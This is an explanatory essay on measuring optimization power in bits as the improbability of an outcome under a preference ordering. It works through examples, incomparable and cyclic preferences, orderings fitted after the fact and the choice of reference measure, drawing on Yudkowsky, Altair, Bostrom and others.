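# Measuring optimization power in bits: how improbable an outcome is under a preference ordering

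## What the measure says and where it came from

Optimization power measures, in bits, how hard an outcome would be to match by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* in September and *Measuring Optimization Power* in October. To calculate it, one finds what share of all possible results would be at least as good as the one a process achieved, then counts how many times the full range of possibilities must be halved to reach that share. A process scores one bit if its result is in the best half, two bits if it is in the best quarter, and about twenty if it is in the best millionth. The calculation doesn't depend on how the process works, so an engineer and natural selection can both have a score.

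Whoever wants to compute a score needs a set of outcomes, meaning the possible results under comparison, at whatever level of detail suits the question. These outcomes need a preference ordering, which is a ranking from worse to better that carries no information about how much better one outcome is than another. They also need a reference measure: weights that represent what would happen without the optimization one is trying to measure. With a finite set the weights can all be equal, and measuring then amounts to counting. The score of an outcome x is

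OP(x) = −log₂ ( μ{y : y ≽ x} / μ(Ω) )

where Ω is the whole set of outcomes, μ is the reference measure, and y ≽ x means that y ranks at least as high as x. The fraction inside the brackets is the tail probability, the share of the reference measure that lies on x itself, on its ties and on everything better. If μ is a probability distribution, its total is 1 and the denominator drops out. Other writers have since proposed rival measures in bits, so it helps to have a separate name for Yudkowsky's original, and "ordinal score" fits, because only the order of the outcomes affects it.

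For the formula to work, the ordering has to be transitive (if A ranks below B and B below C, then A ranks below C) and cover every pair of outcomes, according to *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023), a later attempt to formalize the idea. If some pairs were left unranked, nobody could tell whether the process had beaten a given alternative. The ordering can include ties.

### Eight outcomes

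Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, X0 to X7, and a higher index is better.

| Outcome | Outcomes at least as good | Tail probability | Ordinal score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| X1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| X2 | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| X3 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |

The steps get larger toward the top. Moving from X0 to X1 rules out one outcome in eight and adds about a fifth of a bit, while moving from X6 to X7 rules out one of the two that remain and adds a whole bit. The worst outcome scores zero, so someone who picked blindly from the eight would score about 1.09 bits on average. Altair is uneasy about this, feels that an average state should score zero and a bad one less than zero, and prefers to work with the difference between the scores of two states, for instance before and after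 the process has run. A move from X4 to X6 then scores one bit, and the reverse move scores minus one.

### Why a logarithm, and why the whole tail

Yudkowsky says he uses a logarithm because raw probabilities can be too small to handle or compare. A chance of one in a trillion is only about 40 bits, and it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

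There is a second benefit, which a late commenter on the October post points out: scores add across independent systems. Suppose two separate puzzles have eight possible states each, and a solver leaves both in their best state. The pair has 64 joint states, of which the solver hit one, for a score of 6 bits, or 3 plus 3. Improbabilities multiply and their logarithms add. (For results short of the best, the sum comes out exactly only if "at least as good" means at least as good on each puzzle separately. Under that rule some pairs have no ranking at all, because one pair is better on one puzzle and worse on the other.)

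Counting the whole tail, and not just the outcome that occurred, matters more than taking the logarithm. In Altair's example, we flip three fair coins and prefer more heads to fewer. Each of the eight sequences has probability 1/8, so a score based only on the sequence that came up would always be 3 bits, even for three tails, the worst result. With thirty flips, every sequence would score 30 bits. When we count the tail, three heads still score 3 bits, since one sequence in eight is that good, but two heads score only 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences have two heads or more. No heads scores zero. Counting the tail also keeps the measure usable when outcomes vary continuously. If every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely and higher is better, each individual number has probability zero, so scoring it alone would give infinitely many bits. The tail above 0.75 has probability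 1/4, which gives 2 bits.

### The Corolla, and the trouble with "intelligence"

The idea of optimization power predates the method for measuring it in bits. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal about what goals to give a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2004) warned that the term "Artificial Intelligence" was misleading and that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. By June 2008, in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky was describing a mind's power as its ability to "hit small targets in a large search space". The mind is planning when it searches possible futures and inventing when it searches possible designs. As an example, Yudkowsky noted that jumbling a car's parts at random is very unlikely to produce anything one could travel in.

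In Yudkowsky's September post, the car is a Toyota Corolla, made of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. If those atoms were randomly rearranged once every Planck interval (about 10⁻⁴³ seconds), many ages of the universe would pass before they formed a wheeled wagon, let alone an engine. The target is still small among working vehicles. If only the air conditioner's parts were shuffled, nearly every arrangement would be a recognizable car without working air conditioning, which most drivers would rank lower. The Corolla is not optimal, since some arrangements of the same atoms would make a faster or safer car, but it is optimized, because arrangements at least as good are a tiny fraction of those possible. Yudkowsky does not give its optimization in bits, and he says in both posts that nobody can calculate the exact figure outside small, formal problems. He offers the measure as an ideal for cruder methods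 to approximate.

According to *Optimization*, popular audiences tend to hear this as the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms won't produce a rabbit. Yudkowsky agrees that it won't, but the creationist overlooks natural selection, which keeps some chance mutations and discards others, and so builds up complexity over billions of years. The measure uses random selection as a baseline for comparison, not as an explanation of how the rabbit or the car came to exist.

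What Yudkowsky wanted from all this was a way to talk about powerful minds without first settling what intelligence is. The September post opens by anticipating the question "what do you mean by 'intelligence'?" and replies that, for judging whether an AI could do harm or good on a global scale, the notion of a powerful optimization process is enough. A sceptic may insist that a machine is merely mechanical and does not really think. If its actions wipe out humanity, the victims are no less dead. (Yudkowsky does keep a separate notion of intelligence, as optimization that makes efficient use of resources.)

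Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued at more length against using the word "intelligence". They said that it has competing definitions, and that people like the trait so much that they expect other virtues to come with it. For example, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may turn out more moral than people, citing as partial evidence the negative correlation between criminality and IQ in humans. Muehlhauser and Helm also chose "optimization power" as the replacement, but they used it to mean the ability to fulfil goals "in a wide variety of environments". The ordinal score measures one outcome in one setting, so a high score doesn't show how well the same process would do elsewhere.

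### A small target, or a surprise

Yudkowsky gives two ways to understand the number. Geometrically, it measures how small a target the process hit relative to the size of the space. In terms of belief, it measures how surprised an observer would be to see an outcome at least as good as the actual one, if that observer were convinced that no optimizer (the agent or process being measured, whether or not it has a mind) was present. Information theorists call this quantity surprisal, the negative logarithm of an event's probability, and Altair defines the score in those terms.

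The arithmetic is the same under both readings, but the second, which treats the result as surprise, requires more of the reference measure. We can count arrangements of atoms and get a fraction without assuming that all of them would be equally likely if car factories did not exist. For the result to express surprise, the weights must be probabilities that somebody could actually hold about an unoptimized world. A reference measure of that kind is called a default distribution, and the improbability is always relative to it. Yudkowsky noted in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that "improbably" good designs become probable once there is an optimizer.

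Yudkowsky also compares the score with entropy, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty, in bits, about which state a system is in. Eight equally likely outcomes carry 3 bits of entropy. If only X6 and X7 remain possible, 1 bit is left, and the drop of 2 bits equals the ordinal score of X6. With unequal weights, the drop generally doesn't equal the score, so this is a close analogy rather than an identity. Yudkowsky therefore calls the score negentropy, or negative entropy, "relative to a preference ordering". He gives the physical example of a switch that decides whether the world survives and whose position nobody knows. Forcing it to the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that at least as much entropy go somewhere else, for instance into a photon of waste heat. Total physical entropy has not fallen, but people care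 a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon, so the world has become more orderly relative to their preferences. If an agent's preferences did not separate the things it cares about from the waste heat, it would have nowhere to move the entropy, and the second law would rule out optimization altogether.

### Utility, expected utility and KL divergence

An ordering is enough to score a result that has already happened, but not to judge a gamble. Suppose one plan (a complete rule for what an agent will do) yields X5 for certain, and another yields X7 or X0 on the toss of a coin. The ranking of the eight outcomes doesn't determine which plan is better, because that depends on how much better X7 is than X5. A utility function adds this information by assigning a number to each outcome. The numbers are fixed only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number,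 much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The expected utility of a plan is the average of the utilities it may bring about, weighted by their probabilities. If X0, X5 and X7 have utilities 0, 5 and 7, the certain plan has an expected utility of 5 and the gamble 3.5. If X7 had a utility of 100 instead, the gamble would be better, with an expected utility of 50, though the ordering and every ordinal score would be unchanged. Yudkowsky recognized the need for a utility function in both posts, and suggested that one could then ask what share of possible plans has equal or greater expected utility.

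The other tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and a default distribution Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ ( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum running over all outcomes y. A commenter on *Optimization* suggested using it, and the connection is close. If a process turns the even spread over eight outcomes into an even chance of X6 or X7, the divergence is 2 bits, again the ordinal score of X6. The match is general: cut any default distribution down to a tail, rescale what is left, and the divergence equals the negative logarithm of the tail probability. But KL divergence contains no preferences. A process that always produces X0, the worst outcome, has moved 3 bits from the default, and its ordinal score is zero.

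### Bostrom's "optimization power"

Readers who know the phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) will have met a different quantity. Bostrom is concerned there with how fast a machine might improve once it reaches human level, and models the rate of change in its intelligence as optimization power divided by "recalcitrance". *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, glosses optimization power as the effort people or machines apply to the problem, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes out the simplest case,

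dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

where I is the system's intelligence, αI is the effort the system puts into its own improvement, β is the effort of outsiders such as a research team, and k is a constant recalcitrance. Intelligence then grows exponentially. Benthall also observes that Bostrom gives no units for any of these quantities.

Bostrom's term refers to an input that flows over time, while Yudkowsky's score describes a result. A large team that spends a year on a design and ends up with something worse than nearly every alternative has applied plenty of optimization power in Bostrom's sense but scores almost no bits in Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's score also can't be put into Bostrom's equation, which has no place for an ordering or a reference measure. The two meanings are easy to confuse. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a 2014 forum post, reports searching the index of Bostrom's book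 for a definition and finding only the equation. It then says that Yudkowsky's October post did not directly formalize the term either. That is too harsh, because Yudkowsky's post gives the whole procedure in words, though it has no displayed formula. But Yudkowsky had used the phrase both ways. The June 2008 essay that mentions small targets also describes the history of life on Earth as one of "optimization power in, and optimized products out", which is much closer to Bostrom's meaning.

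## Choosing the outcomes and the preference ordering

An ordinal score requires an ordering that covers every pair of outcomes and contains no cycles. Real preferences violate these conditions fairly often, which results in either several scores instead of one or a score that no longer tracks improvement.

### Outcomes that nobody can compare

Suppose we rate designs for speed and safety, each from X0 to X7, and weight the 64 possible outcomes equally. One design is better than another if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one. Suppose the process produces (X6, X6). Four outcomes, including the result itself, are at least as good on both criteria, so the tail probability is 4/64 and the score is 4 bits. But twelve more outcomes, such as (X7, X3), are better on one criterion and worse on the other. If we count those too, because (X6, X6) is not better than them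 under this ordering, the tail probability rises to 16/64 and the score falls to 2 bits.

We could remove the ambiguity by deciding how speed trades off against safety. The score then depends on the rule we choose.

| How to rank the designs | Outcomes in the tail | Score of (X6, X6) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| By the weaker of the two ratings | 4 | 4 |
| By the sum of the two ratings | 6 | 3.42 |
| By speed, with safety breaking ties | 10 | 2.68 |
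| By the stronger rating, with the other breaking ties | 16 | 2 |

Any complete ranking that preserves the clear comparisons gives between 2 and 4 bits, so someone who can't defend a particular trade-off can still report that range.

It's riskier to leave the pairs unranked and adopt one of the two ways of counting. Take the designs (X7, X0) and (X4, X4), neither of which is better than the other. If we count only outcomes at least as good on both criteria, the designs score 3 and 2 bits. If we also count the unranked outcomes, they score 0.17 and 0.68 bits. Both methods rank two designs that we had declined to rank, and they rank them in opposite orders. Altair's *Draft* avoids this by requiring a complete ordering, which leaves the trade-off to whoever supplies the ordering.

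### Cycles

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky gives an example of a cycle from evolutionary biology. Among three alleles, or gene variants, A can outcompete B, which outcompetes C, which outcompetes A. Suppose each outcome is one allele taking over the population, and the three outcomes have equal weight. The outcomes at least as good as A are A itself and C, so A scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, as do B and C. Selection can keep replacing C with B, B with A and A with C, and although the new allele wins the direct comparison each time, the score never changes. If we instead make the ordering transitive by following the chain of comparisons, all three alleles tie and score zero. Yudkowsky concludes that one can't interpret such a system as optimizing while it goes around the cycle.

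Lara Foster, a commenter on the same post, suspected that people's preferences often form a cycle too. In her example, a man living on the street takes a job because he wants security. Once he is secure, he gets bored and prefers the uncertain life he started with. Nick Tarleton replied that the man makes these judgements at different times and in different circumstances, so they don't amount to a real cycle. Another commenter imagined a jailer who offers food, water or a good book every few hours, and a sensible prisoner who won't pick the same thing each time.

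Both replies work by describing the outcomes more fully. A meal for someone who has just eaten is a different outcome from a meal for someone hungry, and once we separate them the cycle disappears. This is often the right repair, but if we include enough of the circumstances in each outcome, no sequence of choices will count as a cycle, and the ordering will just record whatever the person did. In the same thread, Tim Tyler suggested a more practical check, which is to ask whether someone who has gone around the loop is worse off than if they had stayed put. Yudkowsky had already accepted that neither evolution nor human beings have consistent utility functions, and that calling them optimization processes is an approximation.

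### How much detail to include

We have to choose how finely to describe the outcomes. In the world-saving switch example from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, forcing the switch to "safe" scores 1 bit if the only outcomes are "safe" and "unsafe", with equal weights.

If the description also includes the photon of waste heat, which could end up in any of 1,024 equally likely states, there are 2,048 joint outcomes, and the switch is safe in half of them. If we don't care about the photon, those 1,024 outcomes tie for best, and the score is still 1 bit. So leaving a variable out gives the same score as including it and being indifferent to it, as long as the weights spread evenly over the extra detail.

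The score does change if the preference ordering depends on the photon's state. One commenter asked whether a different mind might see the same event as a "photon maximiser" accidentally hitting a switch. If that mind ranked outcomes only by the photon's state, and the photon landed in the best of the 1,024 states, the event would score 10 bits. Both figures are correct because they are based on different preference orderings.

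On Yudkowsky's account, indifference to the photon also makes optimization possible. Forcing the switch still leaves two possibilities, because the laws of physics don't merge distinct states, but they now differ only in the photon. Suppose that someone ranked every joint state of switch and photon in a jumbled order, with as many good states among the unsafe ones as among the safe ones. The two final possibilities would rank no higher on average than the two they replaced. Yudkowsky calls such rankings "maxentropy preferences" and says that optimizing for them is futile.

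Finer distinctions can also raise a score. Suppose we split X7, the best of eight outcomes, into eight equally likely grades and rank those as well. A process that reaches the top grade now scores 6 bits, up from 3, while one that reaches the lowest grade of X7 still scores 3. Breaking ties can only remove outcomes from the tail, so a score under a coarse ordering is a minimum for every finer ordering that agrees with it. (This assumes that the split leaves X7's total weight alone. Enlarging the set of outcomes in ways that shift the weights is a problem for the reference measure.)

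Altair's advice is to choose the set of outcomes to suit the system being measured. In his *Draft* he imagines space probes that roll to the bottom of craters on a distant planet, and a rocket that carries samples home from it. For the probes, it is probably enough to consider all the possible shapes of the surface. The rocket depends on chemistry and electronics, so the model has to include the ways its atoms might fit together. The rocket's preference ordering is much simpler than its physics. Every state with the samples safely on Earth is at the top, and nearly everything else is equally bad. Under that ordering the score is almost always either large or zero, so it can't distinguish a mission that nearly succeeded from one that never launched.

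### When to take the reading

For a system that changes over time, an outcome is usually the system's state at one moment, and someone has to choose that moment. Altair treats a state's rank as fixed, whatever the state may lead to later. If the ranking depends on whether samples are on Earth, samples in a working rocket on the launch pad are no more optimized than samples that blew up after take-off. A measurement taken before landing therefore misses any progress the mission has made.

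We check two processes three times each, using the eight outcomes from before. The first is at X4 every time. The second is at X1, then X7, then X5.

| | First reading | Second reading | Third reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady process | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Variable process | 0.19 bits | 3 bits | 1.42 bits |

The steady process is ahead if we stop after one reading, and the variable one is ahead if we stop after two or three. An ordering offers few ways to use the whole history. We can compare the best readings, the worst readings or the medians, because these only require ordering the readings. The variable process is ahead on its best reading and its median, but behind on its worst. Choosing the best reading favours a process that peaks once, while choosing the worst favours one that never deteriorates much. Averaging needs numbers, and the labels 0 to 7 are arbitrary. Renaming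 X7 as X100 would sharply raise the average without changing the ordering.

Requiring that things never get worse from one moment to the next would rule out anyone who accepts a temporary loss for a larger gain, such as a surgeon. Adding up the ordinal scores over time would treat the bits as amounts of value. This is a much stronger assumption than a ranking, so that approach belongs with the measures that use utilities.

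*Order-theoretic optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, reaches a similar conclusion. With an ordering of states and an ordering of times, we can easily tell whether a history is going up. Telling whether one history optimizes more strongly than another typically requires more structure, such as a probability measure or a utility function. With a probability measure, we can score each moment, as in the table, but we still have to choose a moment or a way to combine several.

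We can also treat each whole history as a single outcome and rank the histories directly. The comparison is easy if one history is at least as good as another at every moment. Otherwise we have the same problem as with speed and safety, with moments in place of criteria. The simplest alternative is to fix an end date in advance and rank only the states at that date. Anyone who values having enjoyed the time before then can include the memory of it in the description of the final state.

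Even with a fixed date, Yudkowsky's measure doesn't depend on how long the process took to reach the outcome, so it gives 10 bits whether that took five seconds or five years. Dovetail reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, so 10 bits gained in five seconds would be a power of 2 bits per second.

### Whose ordering is it?

In his September post, Yudkowsky requires the ordering to be that of the optimization process itself, "implicit or explicit". Altair drops this requirement and avoids the phrase "preference ordering" because it suggests an agent with a preference represented in its mind, which he regards as a useful special case. "Lower is better" works as an ordering for his probes, even though neither the probes nor the crater wants anything. Dovetail's page also notes that a system may be optimizing without containing an optimizer,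 in which case there is "no one" to say what is better.

One reader of the *Draft* suspected that a solar flare would count as an optimization process under these rules, and Altair more or less agrees. He wants optimization to be a weaker notion than agency, one that covers balls rolling into basins, and he thinks clarifying it first will make agents easier to understand.

A measurer can choose the wrong ordering only if the ordering has to belong to the process. For instance, they might score a chess player who is trying to lose as though they were trying to win. If any ordering is allowed, the score measures how far things have moved in a direction the measurer picked. That is fine for many purposes. A car buyer, for example, can rank cars by their own tastes without asking what the manufacturer was aiming for. But a measurer who can choose any ordering can also give almost any event a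 high score.

### Orderings fitted after the fact

Thirty flips of a fair coin can produce 2³⁰ different strings of heads and tails, about a billion. Whatever string comes up, we can then adopt an ordering that puts exactly that string on top, so that the tail contains one outcome in 2³⁰ and the score is 30 bits. Yudkowsky raises this case in his October post, asking how we would know that no mind had wanted that particular string. When outcomes vary continuously, the same trick gives infinitely many bits, as Altair points out in a second *Draft*, on detecting optimization.

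The economist Robin Hanson raised the general objection in the first comment on *Optimization*. He wrote that unless we begin with fairly narrow beliefs about which preferences are plausible, "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences". He added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

Yudkowsky's answer uses the Minimum Message Length principle, a version of Occam's razor that prefers whichever hypothesis allows the shortest complete description of the data. Suppose we want to tell a friend which of N equally likely outcomes occurred. Naming it from scratch takes log₂ N bits. If our friend already knows the ordering, and knows that the outcome is somewhere in the top fraction p, we only have to pick it out from pN candidates, which takes log₂ N + log₂ p bits. The difference is −log₂ p, which is exactly the ordinal score. But our friend doesn't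 know these things until we send them, so

net saving = ordinal score − bits to describe the ordering − bits to say how high the outcome ranks

The coin string has an ordinal score of 30 bits, but describing an ordering with that string on top requires specifying the string, which also takes about 30 bits. We therefore save nothing, and the added claim that somebody wanted the string probably takes a few more bits. Strings with much shorter descriptions are rare. There are fewer than 2²⁰ messages shorter than 20 bits, so in any language chosen before the flips, fewer than one in a thousand of the 2³⁰ strings can have a description that short.

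Thirty heads in a row would pass the test easily, since "all heads" is a short message. But a shorter description doesn't prove there was a goal. Yudkowsky notes that if a coin always comes up heads, we can just say so, without adding that the coin wants to. He says in the comments that for a single problem, stating the goal may not be much shorter than stating the output. A goal is worth mentioning when the details vary but the result doesn't. For example, a strong chess program makes different moves in every game, but "it wins" is a short description that applies to all of them.

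The reply is therefore strongest when we can watch the same optimizer repeatedly. Suppose our random-looking string of thirty flips came up ten times. Listing all the flips would take 300 bits. Specifying the string once takes about 30, and the repetitions add almost nothing, so we save nearly 270 bits even though the "goal" is arbitrary. Yudkowsky told Hanson that most things we find it useful to call optimizers have preferences that last longer than the intervals between our observations. He thinks this expectation of stability is enough of a starting assumption for dealing with aliens or evolution. Members of the same class, such as humans, also tend to want similar things, so after learning what one wants, we need fewer bits to describe what the next one wants.

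Altair adds a reason to expect preference orderings to have short descriptions. If an optimizer contains a representation of its goal, and the optimizer is only part of the system it acts on, then the representation must be much smaller than a full description of the system. An ordering that takes as many bits to describe as the final state is therefore a poor candidate for an optimizer's real goal. This argument applies to minds and machines that store their goals, but it is less useful for evolution, which has no stored target.

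The phrase "bits to describe" is the weak point, because description length depends on the language. Someone who had already seen the flips could invent a language in which that exact string is a one-letter word. Altair proposes using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the string. This catches patterns that people would miss, such as the binary digits of pi. It still depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, roughly the programming language, as Altair acknowledges in a comment. The lengths in any two such languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the size of a program that translates between them. That difference hardly matters with millions of observations, but with thirty coin flips the translator could easily be longer than the data.

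*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) shows how many choices of ordering there are. It considers codes for every possible ordering of the types of organism that might live in an environment. Three types can be ordered in 6 ways, and there are 720 ways to assign six code words to those orderings. Without a theory, there is no reason to give one ordering a shorter word than another. The theory of natural selection gives us a reason to prefer some codes. If we find an organism of a certain type somewhere, that type probably does well there, so the orderings that rank it first should get the shortest words. These codes save bits only if the theory is right about which organisms live where.

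So the message-length test still needs Hanson's narrow beliefs about plausible preferences, but it moves them into the choice of language, where they are at least explicit and we can commit to them before seeing the result. This is good enough for familiar optimizers, because we have plenty of experience of what people and animals want. Another commenter on *Optimization*, Caledonian, pointed out that our models of what intelligent beings should prefer come from our own preferences, and that with alien or artificial minds we would have to justify any restrictions we imposed. The hardest case is a single event produced by an unfamiliar mind, because a long description of its preferences is only worthwhile if it covers repeated events, and we lack the experience to justify a short one.

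A measurer can avoid most of this by writing down the ordering before looking at the result. If that is too strict, they can write down a short list of candidate orderings beforehand, use the one that gives the highest score, and subtract the base-two logarithm of the list's length from that score. With eight candidates, they subtract 3 bits, so a score of 10 bits becomes 7. This is justified because, without any optimization, the chance that at least one of the eight orderings gives a score of 10 bits or more is at most 8 × 1/1,024, or 1/128, which is the tail probability for a score of 7 bits.

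## Choosing the reference measure

The ordering determines which outcomes fall in the tail, and the reference measure determines their share of the total. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky allows plain counting when the set of outcomes is finite, but he also describes the weights as "some prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities". Counting and using a prior can give very different scores. Take a robot that tidies a room, an example from the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several proposed measures by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel. The room can end up tidy or untidy, so the robot scores 1 bit by counting. But if its owner thinks the room had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, the score is 11 bits.

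### Counting outcomes equally

Anyone can check equal weights, and they are easy to defend when we know how the starting state came about. If someone scrambles a puzzle thoroughly, every position it can reach is about equally likely, so the fraction we get by counting is also the chance that another scramble would produce a position at least as good as the solver's. In most other cases, the score depends on how many outcomes we decide to include.

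In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Tim Tyler objected that many searches have no natural limit, and that enlarging the set of outcomes often makes the problem no harder. If we want to compress the human genome, it probably makes no difference whether we consider programs of up to 1 gigabyte or up to 10. But if we weight all those programs equally and prefer shorter ones, raising the limit to 10 gigabytes adds about 72 billion bits to the score of whatever program we find.

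An agent that prefers small numbers and has to print one will print 0. If the printer allows ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers and the agent scores 33.2 bits. With twenty digits, it scores 66.4 bits for printing the same 0, which was just as easy to find.

We can also pad the set with far-fetched outcomes. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics continue to hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways. With just a million of the latter, anything that prefers an orderly universe scores about 20 bits when the laws continue to hold.

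Padding the top of the ordering with impossible outcomes lowers scores instead. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked what happens when some desirable situations are impossible. Suppose we add eight impossible outcomes, all better than X7, to the eight outcomes X0 to X7. The share of outcomes at least as good as X7 grows from one in eight to nine in sixteen, so X7's score falls from 3 bits to 0.83.

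When outcomes vary continuously, we also have to decide which scale to spread the weights over. Suppose a van has to travel 100 kilometres at a steady speed between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour, and we want it to arrive early. It travels at 75, so the trip takes an hour and twenty minutes. If all speeds are equally likely, half of them are at least that fast, so the van scores 1 bit. If instead all journey times between one and two hours are equally likely, only a third are that short, so it scores 1.58 bits, even though the preference ordering is the same.

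In *davidad's shortform*, the researcher davidad describes the related mistake of treating a measure with a convenient symmetry as a prior, meaning a statement of what somebody believes. The example is forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. A measure that gives every year the same weight stays the same when the calendar is shifted, but there is no reason forecasts should. According to davidad, Laplace and Shannon both made something like this mistake. If nobody could believe the equal weights, they measure only how large a target is, not how surprising it would be to hit it.

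### Infinitely many outcomes

If we remove the printer's limit altogether, we can no longer assign equal probabilities. If every natural number has the same weight, the total is infinite when that weight is positive and zero when it is zero. Neither total can be scaled to 1, so there is no uniform probability distribution over the natural numbers.

Raising the printer's limit step by step doesn't give us a useful score. If small numbers are better, the score of any number we pick grows without bound. If large numbers are better, the score shrinks to zero whether we pick 3 or a million, because nearly all the numbers below a high enough limit are larger than the one we picked.

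A non-uniform measure avoids this by giving later numbers less and less weight, so that the total is finite. The score then depends on how quickly the weights fall. Here are two sets of weights on n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, each adding up to 1.

| Weight on n | Score for printing 0, if small is better | Score for printing 1,000,000, if large is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ | 1 bit | 1,000,000 bits |
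| 1/((n+1)(n+2)) | 1 bit | 19.9 bits |

Both are proper probability distributions. They resolve Tyler's objection, since the agent that prints 0 scores 1 bit, or very slightly less, whether the printer is limited to ten digits, twenty digits or not at all. But they give vastly different scores to the agent that prints a million, and we can't determine which score is right by studying the agent.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed a more principled choice, a Solomonoff prior. This weights each output by the chance that a particular universal computer would produce it when running a random string of bits as its program. Outputs with short programs get most of the weight. (The weights add up to less than 1, because some programs never finish, but the formula for the ordinal score divides by the total anyway.)

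This changes the result of a puzzle that another commenter, Toby, raised in the same thread. One optimizer must output ten million bits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so by counting it scores 9,999,999 bits. Another must output a string of the same length that plays as a pleasant song. It scores less because many more strings qualify, though Toby thought its task was obviously harder. Under a Solomonoff prior, if a 100-bit program can print the ten million zeros, the first optimizer scores at most 100 bits. The song optimizer may still not score higher, because its score depends on the total probability of all pleasant songs, and a few of those might also have short programs. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, and they depend on the choice of computer, just as description lengths do.

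In the comments on his *Draft*, Altair accepts an infinite score in one case. If every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely and lower is better, every outcome has a finite score except exactly 0, which scores infinitely many bits. He thinks this is correct because hitting exactly 0 by chance would be infinitely surprising.

### The world without the optimizer

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use a default distribution even when they could count outcomes. They interpret it as our beliefs about what will happen if we don't act, or if we take some default action. Outcomes that couldn't have happened, such as those that break the laws of physics, get no weight, so adding them to the set of outcomes doesn't change the score, and an orderly universe scores zero.

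This approach fits the idea of the score as surprise, but it isn't clear what "without the optimizer" means. The tidying robot could be absent from the room, idle in the corner, or never built. We could also leave it running and replace its commands with random ones. With some invented probabilities, the same tidy room gets four scores:

| Comparison world | Chance of a tidy room | Robot's score (bits) |
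|---|---|---|
| Someone took the robot away this morning | 1/2,048 | 11 |
| The robot is in the room but off, and people have to step around it | 1/4,096 | 12 |
| Nobody ever built it, so the owner might have hired a cleaner | 1/4 | 2 |
| The robot's motors receive random commands | 1/65,536 | 16 |

Someone deciding whether the robot was worth buying should imagine that it was never built, because they gave up the cleaner for it. Someone deciding whether to charge it today should imagine it idle. An engineer who wants to know whether the control program is useful might compare it with random commands.

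It can be hard to say what counts as an optimizer doing nothing. If a pilot lets go of the controls, the plane may stay on course or crash, depending on whether the autopilot is on. Natural selection has no controls, and although we could imagine the same mutations arising in a population where survival had nothing to do with fitness, we would have invented that null action.

*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished essay sceptical of Yudkowsky's measure, describes the difficulty as a dilemma. If our probabilities cover a system that includes the agent, they already account for its effects. For example, we expect a tidy room in a house with a working robot. If the system excludes the agent, we are applying a "do-operator", a tool from causal inference that sets one part of a model by hand and works out how the rest would respond.

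All four rows of the table require the second option, so we need a model of causes and not just a record of what usually happens. Suppose we looked at houses without robots and found that a quarter of their rooms were tidy. If messy people are more likely to buy robots, this robot's owner would have had a much lower chance of a tidy room without it, and a score of 2 bits would be too low.

### Random outputs

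When the optimizer is a computer, the easiest version to define is the one that replaces its outputs with noise. Suppose an AI affects the world only through a cable that carries a billion bits per second. It can send any of 2^(10⁹) possible signals each second. The default distribution is the probability distribution over outcomes when every signal is equally likely.

Defining the reference measure over the options available to an optimizer helps to separate how well it uses those options from how powerful they are. A paralysed person isn't penalized for failing to raise an arm that no signal from their brain could have raised, and a prisoner isn't penalized for failing to leave a locked cell. If we instead compared the world with and without each person, a foolish king would often outscore a brilliant peasant.

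Using random outputs as the baseline seems to give too much credit for doing nothing, because random outputs can be far more destructive. Suppose we want a car to be undamaged after an hour. If it stays parked, the chance is 99.9%. If its pedals and steering wheel move at random, the chance is perhaps 1 in 1,024. A driver who takes the car out and returns it undamaged scores 10 bits against random controls and about 0.001 bits against a parked car. But someone who leaves the car parked also scores 10 bits against random controls.

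A defender of random outputs can reply that driving without intelligence means pressing the pedals blindly, not leaving the car parked, and that we should expect blind driving to end badly. Most noise is also harmless. Random characters on a screen do almost nothing, and random signals tend to cause serious damage only when they reach something people have designed to have large effects, such as a bulldozer. This defence is fair if we are asking how much the choice of outputs matters. But noise is still not a good description of the status quo, so comparing the optimizer with noise won't tell us how much better off we are for having it.

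We also have to decide what counts as an output. Suppose a friend drives us to an airport through ten intersections, choosing at each one to turn left, turn right or go straight. If only one sequence of choices gets us there in time, random choices would succeed once in 59,049 attempts on average, and the friend scores 15.8 bits. But we could instead have randomized the movements of the steering wheel, or the signals from the friend's brain to their muscles. A car driven that way probably wouldn't reach the first intersection, so the same drive would score much higher.

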